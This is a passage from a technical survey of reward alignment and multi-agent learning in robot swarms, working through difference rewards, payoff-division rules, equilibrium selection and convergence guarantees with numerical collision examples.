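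Replacing l′ by l is safe only if the others would lose no time without robot i. Otherwise the subtracted term depends on the robot's own action through the cycle length, and the proof of alignment no longer applies. Suppose the others would lose 2 seconds without robot i, whichever method it uses. The first method gives a 10-second cycle in which all robots together lose 5 seconds, and the second gives a 20-second cycle in which they lose 9. The second is better for the swarm because its index is lower, at 9/20 = 0.45 against 5/10 = 0.50. After the subtraction, the index is 3/10 = 0.30 for the first method and 7/20 = 0.35 for the second, so the robot would choose the first, which is worse for the swarm.

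### The 2025 reward and its imagined worlds

Kaminka's 2025 article replaces the ratio with a reward in units of payoff. If g is the net gain from a second of work and c is the loss from a second of avoidance, a robot that works for P seconds and avoids others for A seconds contributes gP − cA in each cycle. The difference reward also requires the same sum for a world without robot i. Nobody can observe that world, and Kaminka describes the available ways of deciding what would happen in it as "essentially philosophical".

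The naive way is to assume that the other robots' payoffs would have been the same as they actually were. Their payoffs then cancel, leaving the robot with its own gP − cA, the selfish reward. Kaminka rejects this because robots have bodies, and a robot that has no effect on a collision would have to pass through the others. The assumption also breaks the rule behind the proof, since the others' actual payoffs depend on what robot i did.

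He then sets out two extreme assumptions about what would have happened without robot i. If robot i caused the conflict, the others would have worked for the whole cycle, and each would have gained g × l. If robot i resolved the conflict, the others would have stayed stuck, and each would have lost c × l. The truth should lie between the two. In a collision of two robots, the first assumption is exactly right, because a single robot has nobody to collide with. In a jam of five, removing one robot may leave a jam of four.

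Kaminka also lists three values for the absent robot's own payoff: 0, −c × l if it is stuck in avoidance, and g × l if it works without interruption. The published reward combines the value 0 with the assumption that robot i caused the conflict:

Dᵢ = [gPᵢ − cAᵢ + sum of the others' (gPⱼ − cAⱼ)] − [sum of the others' g(Pⱼ + Aⱼ)]

= gPᵢ − cAᵢ − (g + c) × (sum of the others' avoidance times).

Each second that another robot spends on avoidance counts as g + c, because that robot loses the g it would have gained by working and a further c by avoiding. With g = 1 and c = 0, the values for the doorway are 12, 6, 6 and 0, as in the difference-reward table. A robot with no neighbours receives only its own payoff.

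The article uses the word "benefactor" for both assumptions, so a reader can easily pick the wrong one. It first applies the word to a robot that the others cannot proceed without. A page later, the "so-called benefactor view" is that the conflict would not have happened without the robot. The formula follows the second description, in which the robot causes the conflict.

### Averaging over time makes the reward exact

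The subtracted term in the 2025 reward is g × l for each of the other robots. The cycle length l depends on what robot i does, so in a single cycle this is not a true difference reward. Over a whole run, however, the cycle lengths add up to the duration T. The subtracted terms therefore add up to (n − 1) × g × T, whatever the robots choose. Dividing by T gives

average reward of robot i per second = team payoff per second − (n − 1) × g.

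The last term is constant for a swarm of fixed size, so if robot i changes its strategy, its average reward rises or falls by exactly as much as the team's. The choice between Kaminka's counterfactual assumptions no longer matters. Each subtracts a fixed rate per second of cycle time, so all six combinations differ only by constants.

The argument holds even if the robots have different cycles. Each robot's own cycles cover the whole run, so it is enough to penalize it for every second that another robot spends on avoidance during those cycles.

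Averaging per collision destroys this property. Take two robots with g = 1 and c = 0, and let the first choose between a quick method and a slow one while the second keeps its method:

| Method | Cycle (s) | Avoidance time of each robot (s) | Reward per collision | Reward per second | Team's work per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| slow | 20 | 4 | 12 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

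The slow method looks better per collision, with a reward of 12 against 8, so a learner that takes the plain average of the rewards it has received for each method would choose it. This is the same kind of reversal as with working time per collision. Reward per second ranks the two methods correctly, and in both rows it is exactly 1 less than the team's figure.

Averaging over time also shows how close the 2025 reward is to the aligned index. When the robots share a cycle, P = l − A, and the reward per second becomes

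g − (g + c) × (all robots' avoidance times added up)/l.

The fraction equals the aligned index if we assume the other robots would have lost no time without robot i. The two rewards therefore rank actions identically, and g and c do not affect the ranking. The choice between the rewards matters only because of how a learning rule averages them.

### What robots use in place of the others' times

Both rewards include other robots' avoidance times, which a swarm robot cannot see. The designer could avoid the problem if the robots could communicate or if a simulator supplied the times. Douchan and colleagues tried this in a warehouse simulator, with a difference reward computed from delivered items. The reward subtracts the deliveries that the robot's neighbours would have made during the time they lost, so it needs each neighbour's delivery rate and avoidance time.

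Kaminka and Douchan's robots instead estimate the extra avoidance time H as the number of affected neighbours times a delay for each. A robot can count the neighbours around it when the collision starts, but it has to estimate the delay from its own experience. Kaminka and Douchan propose six ways to do so.

Applied to the doorway, all six fail. Suppose that the other robot pushes half the time, so that pushing costs a robot 6 seconds on average and backing off costs it 8. Suppose also that the robot has so far backed off in three collisions out of four. It then computes these indices, of which it prefers the lower:

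| Assumed delay to the neighbour | Delay (s) | Index for pushing | Index for backing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (plain EI) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| the robot's own avoidance time in this collision | 6 or 8 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| its mean avoidance time over all past collisions | 7.5 | 0.675 | 0.775 |
| the mean of its averages for each method | 7 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| the lowest of its averages for each method | 6 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
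| the highest of its averages for each method | 8 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| the neighbour's true avoidance time | 11 or 3 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

All six estimates favour pushing, while the true times favour backing off by a wide margin. This failure does not depend on the numbers in the doorway example. If every cycle has the same length and the number of neighbours is fixed, four of the estimates add the same amount to every method's index. The zero estimate adds nothing, and using the robot's own time in the current collision as the estimate multiplies every index by the same factor. None of this changes the order, so a robot using any of the six estimates ranks its methods exactly as EI does.

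The estimate in Kaminka's 2025 reward has the same weakness. The robot assumes that its neighbours have the same g and c as itself, and replaces each neighbour's avoidance time by its own mean avoidance time Ā from earlier cycles. If n counts the robot itself and the robots it can sense, its reward is

gP − cA − (n − 1) × (g + c) × Ā.

With equal cycles and a fixed n, the last term is the same for every method, so the robot again prefers whichever method takes it the least time. Even if it kept a separate mean for each method, the penalty would be lowest for pushing, because pushing is quickest for the pusher.

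Shtossel and Kaminka write that EI and a plain selfish reward are generally not aligned with the swarm, but that their difference-reward versions are guaranteed to be. That guarantee covers only the version that uses the other robots' true times, whereas the formula their robots use contains the estimate Ā. They warn that such approximations can be surprisingly brittle.

The underlying problem is that pushing and backing off affect the neighbour differently, while the robot's estimates treat the neighbour as a copy of itself. Symmetry could still help if a robot could tell afterwards which method its neighbour had used. In the doorway, a robot loses 8 seconds more when the other pushes than when the other backs off, whatever it does itself. It could therefore infer that its own pushes delay others by 8 seconds more than backing off would. The robots in these experiments cannot recognise each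 other's methods, so a designer would have to add that ability to use this approach.

Counting only the neighbours within sensing range is a smaller problem. Kaminka argues that a robot outside that range takes no part in the collision and loses no time to it. It may be losing time to another collision, but if robot i's choice does not affect that loss, leaving it out does not change the ranking of i's choices. A queue at the nest is an exception, because a robot that blocks the entrance also delays robots at the back of the line that it cannot sense.

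### Where the estimates do help

The estimates can change a robot's choice when methods lead to cycles of different lengths. Suppose a robot that pushes spends 2 seconds doing so and has its next collision 10 seconds after the last. If it backs off, it spends 5 seconds but then has a clear path, and the cycle lasts 20 seconds. A robot using EI prefers pushing, because 2/10 = 0.20 is lower than 5/20 = 0.25. With one neighbour and the lowest-average estimate, the robot adds 2 seconds in both cases. It then prefers backing off, because the index is (2 + 2)/10 = 0.40 for pushing and (5 + 2)/20 = 0.35 for backing off.

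The added seconds act as a fixed penalty per collision. A robot that pushes collides twice as often, so it incurs the penalty twice as often. This corrects an omission in EI, which does not count the time each collision takes from at least one other robot. A method that leads to fewer collisions saves that time as well. The penalty grows with the number of neighbours, so frequent collisions are penalised most in a crowd.

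Whether the new choice is better for the swarm depends on the neighbour's true delay. If the neighbour loses 2 seconds under either method, the summed overhead is 0.40 for pushing and 0.35 for backing off, so the estimate led the robot to the better method. If the neighbour loses as much time as the robot, the figures are 4/10 = 0.40 and 10/20 = 0.50, so pushing is better, as EI ranked it. The estimate based on the robot's own time in the present collision would have kept pushing, because with a fixed number of neighbours it always ranks methods as EI does, even when cycles differ in length.

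Kaminka concedes that using a robot's own mean has no formal basis, and reports that experiments with the mean, minimum and maximum were largely inconclusive. This is to be expected when cycle lengths differ little, since all three then produce the same ranking. He names bounds on the estimation error as a primary open question.

### Other ways to split the team's payoff

Utility design is a separate literature on how to divide a team's payoff among agents so that their selfish choices serve the team. Much of it builds on the distributed welfare games of Jason Marden and Adam Wierman. In these games, each agent chooses among resources, such as search areas or targets. Each resource produces a payoff that depends on which agents chose it, and a distribution rule divides that payoff among them. This format fits robots choosing where to forage but does not exactly fit robots choosing collision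 methods.

The simplest rule gives the agents at a resource equal shares. The Shapley value gives each agent the amount it adds to the payoff when the agents arrive one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. When the agents are interchangeable, these two rules give the same shares. The marginal contribution rule gives an agent the amount the payoff would lose if that agent left, which is the same as the difference reward.

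In a small example, two robots choose between a patch with 10 items and a patch with 4, and one robot is enough to clear either. The optimum is one robot at each patch, for a total of 14. Under equal shares or the Shapley value, two robots at the large patch get 5 each. Neither will leave for the small patch, where it would get only 4, so together they collect 10. Under the marginal contribution rule, a second robot at the large patch earns 0 because it adds nothing. It would earn 4 at the small patch, so it moves there and the pair collects all 14 items.

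The Shapley value has a different advantage in that its shares add up to the total, a property economists call "budget balance". Paccagnan notes that no other distribution rule he considers has this property. For example, the marginal contributions of the two robots at the large patch add up to 0, although the robots collect 10 items. Gopalakrishnan (2013) lists the marginal contribution and the Shapley value, including its weighted variants, among the rules that guarantee a stable outcome, which here means an equilibrium in which each agent sticks to one action.

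The designer of a single swarm doesn't need a balanced budget, because a reward is only a number in a robot's program and nobody has to pay it. The Shapley value is also the hardest rule to compute, since it generally requires the payoff of every subset of the robots at a resource. For 20 robots that is more than a million subsets (2²⁰), while the difference reward requires only the payoffs with and without the robot.

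Aligned rewards can still have bad equilibria. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) points out that the marginal contribution rule and a shared team payoff have the same price of anarchy. The two rewards differ only by a term that the agent cannot influence, so they have the same equilibria, including the worst one. In the earlier example, two robots both swerve left and get 30 seconds of work, although both swerving right would give 32. The difference reward would leave both outcomes stable, and the one a pair of learners reaches would depend on the learning rule.

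Adrian Vetta showed in 2002 that in games with marginal-contribution payoffs, the worst equilibrium still achieves at least half the optimum if returns diminish and the total never falls as agents join. Foraging in a crowded arena violates the last condition, because past some density each extra robot lowers the total.

Researchers have also searched for the payoff rule with the best worst case. In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, the designer chooses a rule before knowing which task the agents will face, and judges it by its worst equilibrium over a family of tasks. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* finds the best such rule by solving a linear optimisation problem, and compares its guarantee with that of the shared team payoff for a sample of generated welfare functions. However, an optimised rule need not have the team's payoff as its potential, so improving the worst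 case may mean that the system optimum is no longer an equilibrium.

| Reward | Is the system optimum always an equilibrium? | What is needed to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| own working time, or EI | no | the robot's own clock |
| the whole team payoff | yes | the team's payoff |
| an equal share of the whole team payoff | yes | the team's payoff and the number of robots |
| difference reward | yes | the team's payoff with and without the robot |
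| difference reward with estimated delays | no | the robot's own clock and a count of neighbours |
| Shapley value at each resource | no, but some equilibrium exists | the payoff of every subset of robots at the resource |
| payoff optimised for the price of anarchy | no, but the worst equilibrium is as good as possible | a rule computed in advance for the family of tasks |

The equal share in the third row is a share of the whole swarm's payoff, not of a single resource. A robot's reward changes by 1/n of any change in the total, so whatever raises its reward also raises the total. Dividing by n shrinks the robot's own effect and the noise from the other robots by the same factor, so this reward is as hard to learn from as the undivided total.

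Budgets start to matter when robots belong to different owners and rewards are real payments. *Compensation Design* (2026) studies agents who bear private costs for taking part and share a limited budget. There, the standard Shapley rule may have no equilibrium in which each agent sticks to one action, so its guarantee from the simpler games no longer holds.

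## Choosing a learning rule, and where it settles

An aligned reward makes the system optimum an equilibrium, but worse equilibria can also exist. Which one a swarm reaches depends on its learning rule, the procedure each robot uses to choose its next action based on past rewards.

### Keeping left or keeping right

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a warehouse aisle, and each can keep to its own left or right. A cycle lasts 20 seconds. If both keep left, they pass and lose 2 seconds each. Their grippers stick out on the left, so two robots that keep right pass gripper to gripper and lose 4 seconds each. If one keeps left and the other right, they block each other and lose 8 seconds each. A robot alone in the aisle would work for all 20 seconds, so the difference reward is the pair's working time minus 20.

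| First robot | Second robot | Total avoidance (s) | Total work (s) | Difference reward of each (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 4 | 36 | 16 |
| right | right | 8 | 32 | 12 |
| left | right | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| right | left | 16 | 24 | 4 |

Both matched choices are Nash equilibria. If only one robot stops keeping right, its reward falls from 12 to 4, so two robots that both keep right will keep doing so. They lose 11 per cent of the working time they could have had, or 48 minutes per robot in an eight-hour shift.

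Both conventions would also be stable if each robot were rewarded with the pair's total working time. Like the swerving robots example, this contradicts Kaminka's claim, which Shtossel and Kaminka repeat in 2026, that an equilibrium under a shared reward also maximises that reward. Kaminka and Douchan more carefully promise "at least a local optimum".

Early habits decide which convention wins. Suppose a robot meets many others, and a share q of them keep left. Keeping left earns it 16q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 12q on average, and keeping right earns 4q + 12(1 − q) = 12 − 8q, so keeping left is better once q exceeds 0.4. If all the robots start by choosing at random, q is about a half, and learning pulls the swarm towards the better convention. If instead each robot starts with a fixed habit chosen by coin toss, the chance that fewer than 40 per cent keep left is 13 per cent in a swarm of 20 and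 under 2 per cent in a swarm of 100, so in this game a larger swarm is more likely to start above the threshold.

### The climbing game

Random starts help in the aisle because the penalty for a mismatch is the same whichever convention a robot was aiming for. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998) introduces the climbing game, which lacks that property. Two agents have three actions each, and both receive the payoff in the cell they jointly choose.

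| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B | Column agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row agent plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row agent plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The optimum is for both agents to play A, but an agent that does not yet know this has to try A while the other is still experimenting. Against a partner that chooses at random, either agent averages −6.3 by playing A. C has the highest average for both, 1.7 for the row agent and 3.7 for the column agent, so both soon settle on C and receive 5. The row agent then finds that B earns 6 against C and switches. The column agent can then earn 7 by switching to B as well.

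The climb stops at that point because either agent would do better with A than with B only if the other played A at least 47 per cent of the time and B the rest. An agent that plays B but explores in one choice out of ten, picking among all three actions, plays A only about 3 per cent of the time. Against this partner, A earns about −28 on average. Two robots in a swarm would face the same difficulty with a quick manoeuvre that clears the nest entrance if both use it but jams them if only one does.

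Exploration causes more trouble in larger groups. If each robot explores in 10 per cent of its choices, at least one robot is exploring 19 per cent of the time in a group of two and 88 per cent of the time in a group of twenty. A robot in a large jam therefore rarely sees what its action would earn if the others all did their part.

### Optimistic learners

Laëtitia Matignon, Guillaume Laurent and Nadine Le Fort-Piat surveyed such failures in *Independent Reinforcement Learners in Cooperative Markov Games* (2012). They call the optimum of the climbing game a "shadowed" equilibrium because the penalties for a mismatch hide it. Other difficulties they list are exploration by other learners, random rewards, rewards that shift while others learn, and agreeing on one of several equally good equilibria. They also compared several variants of Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of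 what each action earns.

In distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed in 2000, each agent keeps the highest reward it has received for each action and ignores lower ones, on the assumption that the other agent's action caused them. In the climbing game, both agents eventually value A at 11 and B at 7, so both play A.

Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that raises an estimate quickly when the reward exceeds it and lowers it slowly when the reward falls short. Suppose an agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward a higher reward and a hundredth of the way toward a lower one. Against a partner that acts at random, its estimate for A hovers around 6.7, while its estimates for the other two actions stay below 5.5. Both agents therefore prefer A, although A's true average reward against such a partner is −6.3.

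Spiros Kapetanakis and Daniel Kudenko (2002) proposed another remedy, which gives an action a bonus based on its highest reward so far and how often that reward has occurred. It solves the climbing game but fails in a version where the reward in every cell is random.

Randomness is a serious problem for optimistic learning in a real swarm, where avoidance times vary between collisions. Suppose one method always earns 14, while another usually earns 10 but earns 18 in one collision out of fifty. An agent that remembers only the best reward will settle permanently on the second method. Hysteretic learning is less affected, but the designer has to guess how much of the variation in reward comes from the other robots and how much from chance.

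### Rules that need only a robot's own reward

The simplest rule in the rational-swarm experiments is stateless Q-learning, which treats all collisions alike. After each collision, the robot moves its estimate for the method it used part of the way towards the reward r it received:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a)).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a robot in the aisle has an estimate of 10 for keeping left and 8 for keeping right. It keeps left, meets a robot that keeps right, and earns 4. With α = 0.1, the estimate for left falls to 10 + 0.1 × (4 − 10) = 9.4, and the robot still prefers left. With α = 0.5, it falls to 7, so one unlucky meeting reverses the preference. Hartman reports that Kaminka and colleagues used a rate of 0.5 in 2010, giving up convergence so that the robots would adapt quickly.

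If the reward odds are fixed, a single learner's estimates converge to the true averages as long as it keeps trying every action and gradually lowers α. In a swarm, each robot's reward odds change as the others learn, so this guarantee no longer applies.

Cycles also differ in length, and a plain average over collisions can then rank methods wrongly. Continuous-time Q-learning makes the learning rate depend on the cycle length l. In Shtossel and Kaminka's notation it is

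α = 1 − e^(−λl),

where λ is a constant. The formula gives two 10-second cycles with the same result exactly as much weight as one 20-second cycle. Take the robot that lost half of a 4-second cycle and a twentieth of a 40-second cycle. With λ = 0.001 per second, the learning rates are 0.004 and 0.039, so the long cycle counts about ten times as much. The weighted average comes to about 9 per cent, the true share of lost time, where the plain average gave 27.5.

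The new learning rate does not help if the reward is a total for the whole cycle. For the quick and slow methods compared earlier, the estimates still converge to the rewards per collision, 8 and 12, and the robot chooses the slow method. The designer has to divide the reward by the cycle length before the robot learns from it.

In bandit methods, the robot treats its avoidance methods like slot machines with unknown payouts. The best known is UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound". Hartman's continuous-time version estimates the value of a method as the total reward it has brought divided by the total time spent on it, which is the correct average. In each collision, the robot picks the method with the highest score:

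score(a) = Q(a) + √(2 ln N / n(a)),

where N is the number of collisions so far and n(a) is the number in which the robot used method a. The second term is a bonus for methods the robot has rarely tried.

Suppose a robot has kept left 80 times, earning 0.7 per second on average, and right 20 times, earning 0.5. With the bonuses added, the scores are 0.70 + 0.34 = 1.04 for left and 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18 for right, so it keeps right. If every robot it meets now keeps left, it earns 0.2 per second each time, and it keeps right six times in a row before the bonus shrinks enough that it switches back to left.

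When reward probabilities are fixed, the number of inferior choices UCB1 makes grows only logarithmically with the number of collisions. Hartman points out that parallel learning may break this guarantee, because each robot's exploration changes the others' rewards. She also tested a discounted version, which gives old rewards less weight, and it performed the same as the plain version or slightly worse with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9.

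The reward in Hartman's full algorithm can fail to favour the better convention. It is the working time P minus the number of neighbours times the robot's mean working time with the same method. With one neighbour, the two terms cancel on average, so in the aisle both conventions earn about 0. With two neighbours and the same working times, keeping left earns 18 − 36 = −18 and keeping right earns 16 − 32 = −16, so the reward favours keeping right even though keeping left gives more working time. Hartman's simulated swarms still did well, possibly because the number of neighbours varies from one collision to the next.

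### Rules that favour the best outcome

Even robots that know their payoffs can fail to coordinate if they all adjust at once. Suppose one robot in the aisle keeps left and the other keeps right, so they block each other. If each then switches to the best reply to the other's last move, they block each other again, and the cycle repeats. Robots can break it by taking turns to adjust or by changing their behaviour gradually.

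In fictitious play, a gradual method, each player records how often the others choose each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Smyrnakis and Veres (2018), in *Fictitious play for cooperative action selection in robot teams*, speed it up with Kalman filters, which can track a partner's changing behaviour. They prove that their version converges to a Nash equilibrium in potential games, which they note may be a global or a local optimum of the team's task. Each robot must also observe the others' actions, which the foraging robots cannot do.

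Log-linear learning can get a team out of an inferior equilibrium. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) describes the procedure, which picks one player at random while the others repeat their previous actions. That player chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(U(a)/T), where U(a) is the reward a would bring against the others' current actions. When the temperature T is high, the choice is almost random, and when T is near zero, the player almost always takes the best reply.

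Suppose both robots in the aisle keep right and T = 2. The chosen robot would earn 12 by keeping right and 4 by keeping left, so it switches to left with probability e² / (e² + e⁶), or 1.8 per cent. If the other robot gets the next turn, it will almost certainly switch to left too, because it would earn 16 there and only 4 by staying right. If the same robot is chosen again, it will almost certainly switch back to right.

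In a potential game, the long-run share of time the players spend in each joint action is proportional to e^(Φ/T), where Φ is the potential. With the difference reward, Φ is the pair's working time.

| Temperature T | Share of time both keep left | Average number of turns to get from both right to both left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 18 |
| 2 | 88% | 112 |
| 1 | 98% | about 6,000 |

As the noise shrinks, the robots spend nearly all their time at the best joint action, but they take much longer to get there.

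Log-linear learning also works in larger groups. In *graphical coordination games*, agents on a network try to match their neighbours on one of two conventions. According to *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (2019), log-linear learning selects the convention with the higher total payoff whatever the shape of the network.

The conditions are demanding for a swarm because a robot has to know what each of its actions would earn against the others' current choices, including those it did not take. A variant called binary log-linear learning compares the current action with only one alternative. *Binary Log-Linear Learning with Stochastic Communication Links* (Muralidharan, Yan and Mostofi, 2014) extends it to robots whose messages sometimes get lost. Jason Marden and Jeff Shamma have shown that players can also use a version based only on the payoffs they receive.

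The guarantee also depends on the game. *Potential Games Design Using Local Information* (2018) notes that when players have only local information, the guarantee holds if each player's reward depends only on its neighbours, but not for potential games in general. The standard proof also assumes that payoffs do not depend on history. *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments* (2021) says it is unclear how to apply the proof when they do, as in foraging, where the nearest items run out first.

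*Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Jason Marden, Peyton Young and Lucy Pao, 2014) presents a trial-and-error rule that favours the joint action with the highest total payoff, even if that action is not an equilibrium. Each agent needs to know only its own payoff, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Each agent remembers a baseline action, the payoff it brought, and a label, "content" or "discontent". A content agent repeats its baseline action, except that with a tiny probability ε^c it tries another. A discontent agent picks an action at random. A content agent whose action and payoff both match its baseline stays content. In every other case, the agent becomes content with the new action and payoff u with probability ε^(1 − u), and discontent otherwise, so it rarely becomes content with a low payoff.

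In the doorway, the payoffs can be the robots' own working times divided by 20, the selfish reward that led both robots to push. Suppose both robots are discontent, have just tried a joint action, and ε = 0.01. The chance that both become content is 16 per cent if both backed off, 4 per cent if one of them pushed, and 1 per cent if both pushed. In general, this chance is ε raised to the number of agents minus their total payoff, so it is highest for the joint action with the highest total payoff. As ε shrinks, the agents spend almost all their time at the system optimum, even without an aligned reward.

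The rule has two weaknesses for robots. An agent treats any change in its payoff as a sign that another agent has changed its behaviour, so randomly varying avoidance times would repeatedly make it discontent. The exponent c must also be at least the number of agents, so with 20 robots and ε = 0.01, a robot would practically never experiment (the probability is at most 10⁻⁴⁰ per collision).

| Rule | What each robot needs | What theory promises |
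|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, UCB1 | its own rewards | good choices for a single learner with fixed odds |
| Optimistic Q-learning | its own rewards, without randomness | can find the optimum when all receive the same payoff |
| Fictitious play | the others' actions and its own payoff table | some equilibrium of a potential game |
| Log-linear learning | the reward of each action against the others' present choices, and turns | the highest potential almost all the time, as noise shrinks |
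| Marden, Young and Pao's rule | its own rewards, without randomness | the highest total payoff almost all the time, as ε shrinks |

### Several types of collision

If robots distinguish types of collision, a robot's action also affects which type it meets next. Each robot then has to learn a policy that assigns each type either an action or a probability for each action.

In Hartman's example with easy and hard collisions, robots did best by accepting no work in a hard collision so that all later collisions would be easy. A learner can discover this if it adds to each reward the estimated value of the next collision, multiplied by a discount factor γ. If one learner controlled both robots, accepting no work in a hard collision would be worth 9γ/(1 − γ), against 1/(1 − γ) for always taking the small immediate gain, so the learner would choose correctly for any γ above 1/9. Hartman's bandit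 rule corresponds to γ = 0, so it chooses wrongly.

A Markov potential game extends the idea of a potential to such games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a game with a single potential function of the joint policy and the state. If one player changes its policy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's long-run payoff. A joint policy with the highest potential is a Nash equilibrium, and a finite Markov potential game has at least one equilibrium in which no player randomises.

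Every game with a shared payoff is a Markov potential game. When rewards differ between players, using a difference reward in each collision does not guarantee a Markov potential game, because the subtracted term can depend on the type of collision, which the robot influences through its earlier actions. The game is one if actions do not affect which type comes next and each type's payoff table is a potential game. Hartman's assumption that every type is equally likely to follow satisfies the first condition. Kaminka's 2025 reward gives a Markov potential game without that assumption if the robots know each other's true avoidance times and average over time, because the subtracted terms then add up to the same total under every policy.

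Most convergence results for these games concern independent policy gradient. Each robot stores a probability for each action and shifts it in the direction that raises its own expected reward. In the aisle, if the other robot keeps left with probability q, the gradient for keeping left is 20q − 8. With a step size of 0.01, if both robots start at 0.5, each first moves to 0.52, and they end up keeping left. If both start at 0.3, each first moves to 0.28, and they end up keeping right. Of all possible pairs of starting probabilities, 68 per cent lead to keeping left, the better convention, and the rest lead to keeping right.

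The convergence theorems reviewed in *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on human control of AI agents, guarantee an equilibrium but not necessarily the best one. Leonardos and colleagues proved in 2022 that independent policy gradient reaches a Nash equilibrium in any Markov potential game, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the precision required. That year, Fox and colleagues showed that a variant, natural policy gradient, always converges, even with a constant learning rate.

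More recent work relaxes the assumptions by studying Markov α-potential games, in which the potential tracks each player's incentives only up to an error α. This is closer to the situation of robots that estimate one another's delays. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) studies regret, the gains that players who learn separately miss by not switching to a better policy of their own. It includes players who update at different times, and it applies its method to congestion games, in which players slow each other down on shared facilities.

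*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies players who see only part of the state, as swarm robots do. Each player bases its policy on a window of its last m observations and actions. It plays many episodes with its current policy, uses them to estimate how its own situation changes and what it earns, computes the best action for each window, and moves its policy a small step towards that action. With high probability, one of the joint policies reached during learning is an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players never communicate, and the amount of data they need does not grow exponentially with the number of players.

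The main condition is that each player's state evolves independently of what the others do. Colliding robots do not meet it, because a robot that pushes another aside directly changes the other's position. The players' memory of the distant past must also fade, and every observation must have at least some minimum probability β in every state. The bound on the number of episodes is also very large. With two actions, a two-step window, β = 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the factors that depend only on these numbers multiply to 640 billion.

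*Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2023) combines log-linear learning with Q-learning for games with states. The players reach a near-optimal equilibrium if they all receive the same payoff. The method is hard to extend to other potential games because each state's payoff table includes estimates of future payoffs, and this combined table may not be a potential game even if the immediate payoffs form one.

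### How bad the worst equilibrium can be

If a designer cannot control which equilibrium a swarm reaches, shared payoffs do not in general limit the loss. Suppose a mismatch in the aisle made both robots lose the whole cycle, and two robots that kept right lost 19 seconds each. Keeping right would still be an equilibrium, but the robots would do 2 seconds of work per cycle instead of 36, a price of anarchy of 18.

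Adrian Vetta's guarantee of half the optimum, which requires diminishing returns and a total that never falls as agents join, has a short proof. Let W be the total payoff, and suppose each agent's reward is its marginal contribution. The proof starts from an equilibrium and adds a copy of each agent that takes its action from the optimum:

1. Additional agents never lower the total, so the enlarged group achieves at least W(optimum).
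2. Because returns diminish, each copy adds at most what its original would earn by switching to that action alone.
3. At an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching alone, so each copy adds at most its original's present reward.
4. Because returns diminish, the present rewards sum to at most W(equilibrium).

The enlarged group therefore achieves at most twice W(equilibrium), so the equilibrium is worth at least half the optimum.

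Self-interested robots can settle on choices that collect only half the possible items. Suppose two patches hold 10 items each, and one robot can clear either patch. The first robot can reach both patches, but the second can reach only the nearer one. If the first goes to the nearer patch and the second stays at the nest, neither gains by changing its choice alone, and they collect 10 items instead of the possible 20.

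Tim Roughgarden showed in 2009 that bounds of this kind can hold even if the agents never settle down, as long as each agent's average reward is no worse than any single action would have earned against the same play by the others. Exp3, a bandit rule that randomises its choices, achieves this in the long run using the agent's own rewards, without assuming that the odds of reward stay fixed. With two methods and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall from the best single method is at most 69 over 500 collisions, or 0.14 per collision. Over 50,000 collisions, this limit falls to 0.014 per collision.

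The first step of the proof fails in a crowded arena, so the guarantee is more useful for robots that spread out over search areas than for robots that collide at a nest.

### The open convergence question

In 2025, Kaminka found no proof that robots learning separately from difference rewards converge to the equilibrium with the highest collective payoff, either with the exact reward or with the version that uses estimated delays, although even UCB1 and Q-learning work well in practice. He says this is hard to prove because each robot's rewards shift as the others learn and because there may be several equilibria.

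In the aisle example, policy gradient with the exact difference reward ends at the worse convention from 32 per cent of starting points, so no theorem can guarantee that this rule reaches the optimum in every game and from every start. A proof that learning reaches the optimum would need either a restriction on the game, for instance that a random start already favours the optimum, or a rule that keeps experimenting. Log-linear learning and the rule of Marden, Young and Pao keep experimenting, but they require information, repeatable payoffs or amounts of time that a swarm does not have.

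When robots estimate one another's delays, the optimum may not be an equilibrium. Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* that even a slight misalignment between individual and collective interests can lead a whole swarm to a Nash equilibrium worse than the social optimum. In the doorway, all six of Kaminka and Douchan's estimates favour pushing, so a better learning rule would only lead the robots to the wrong outcome sooner.

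## Modelling continuous motion with differential games

So far, each robot has picked from a short list of manoeuvres that its designer defined in advance. That is enough for slow robots that can stop almost at once, but it is too coarse when the shape of the path matters, as it does for a car that has to brake early or a drone that can pass above another. Two drones swapping places lose very little time if one climbs slightly and the other descends while both keep flying, but no routine for backing off or turning away produces that path.

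Alternatively, each robot can choose its speed and direction at every moment. *Energy-Optimal Multi-Agent Navigation as a Strategic-Form Game* (2024) treats an agent's entire control trajectory as a single action, so each player has infinitely many actions. A simpler option is to give the robots a fixed order of priority, but in many problems any order imposed from outside is provably suboptimal, according to the same paper.

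### Motion, costs and two kinds of equilibrium

A differential game, unlike the tree of collisions, is played in continuous time, and its state follows differential equations that the players steer. The state x lists the positions of all robots and, where they matter, their speeds and headings. Each robot i has a control uᵢ, such as its acceleration and steering, and an equation of motion

dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ, uᵢ, t).

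Each robot also has a cost, which it tries to keep low:

Jᵢ = ∫ Lᵢ(x, u) dt + Sᵢ(x(T)).

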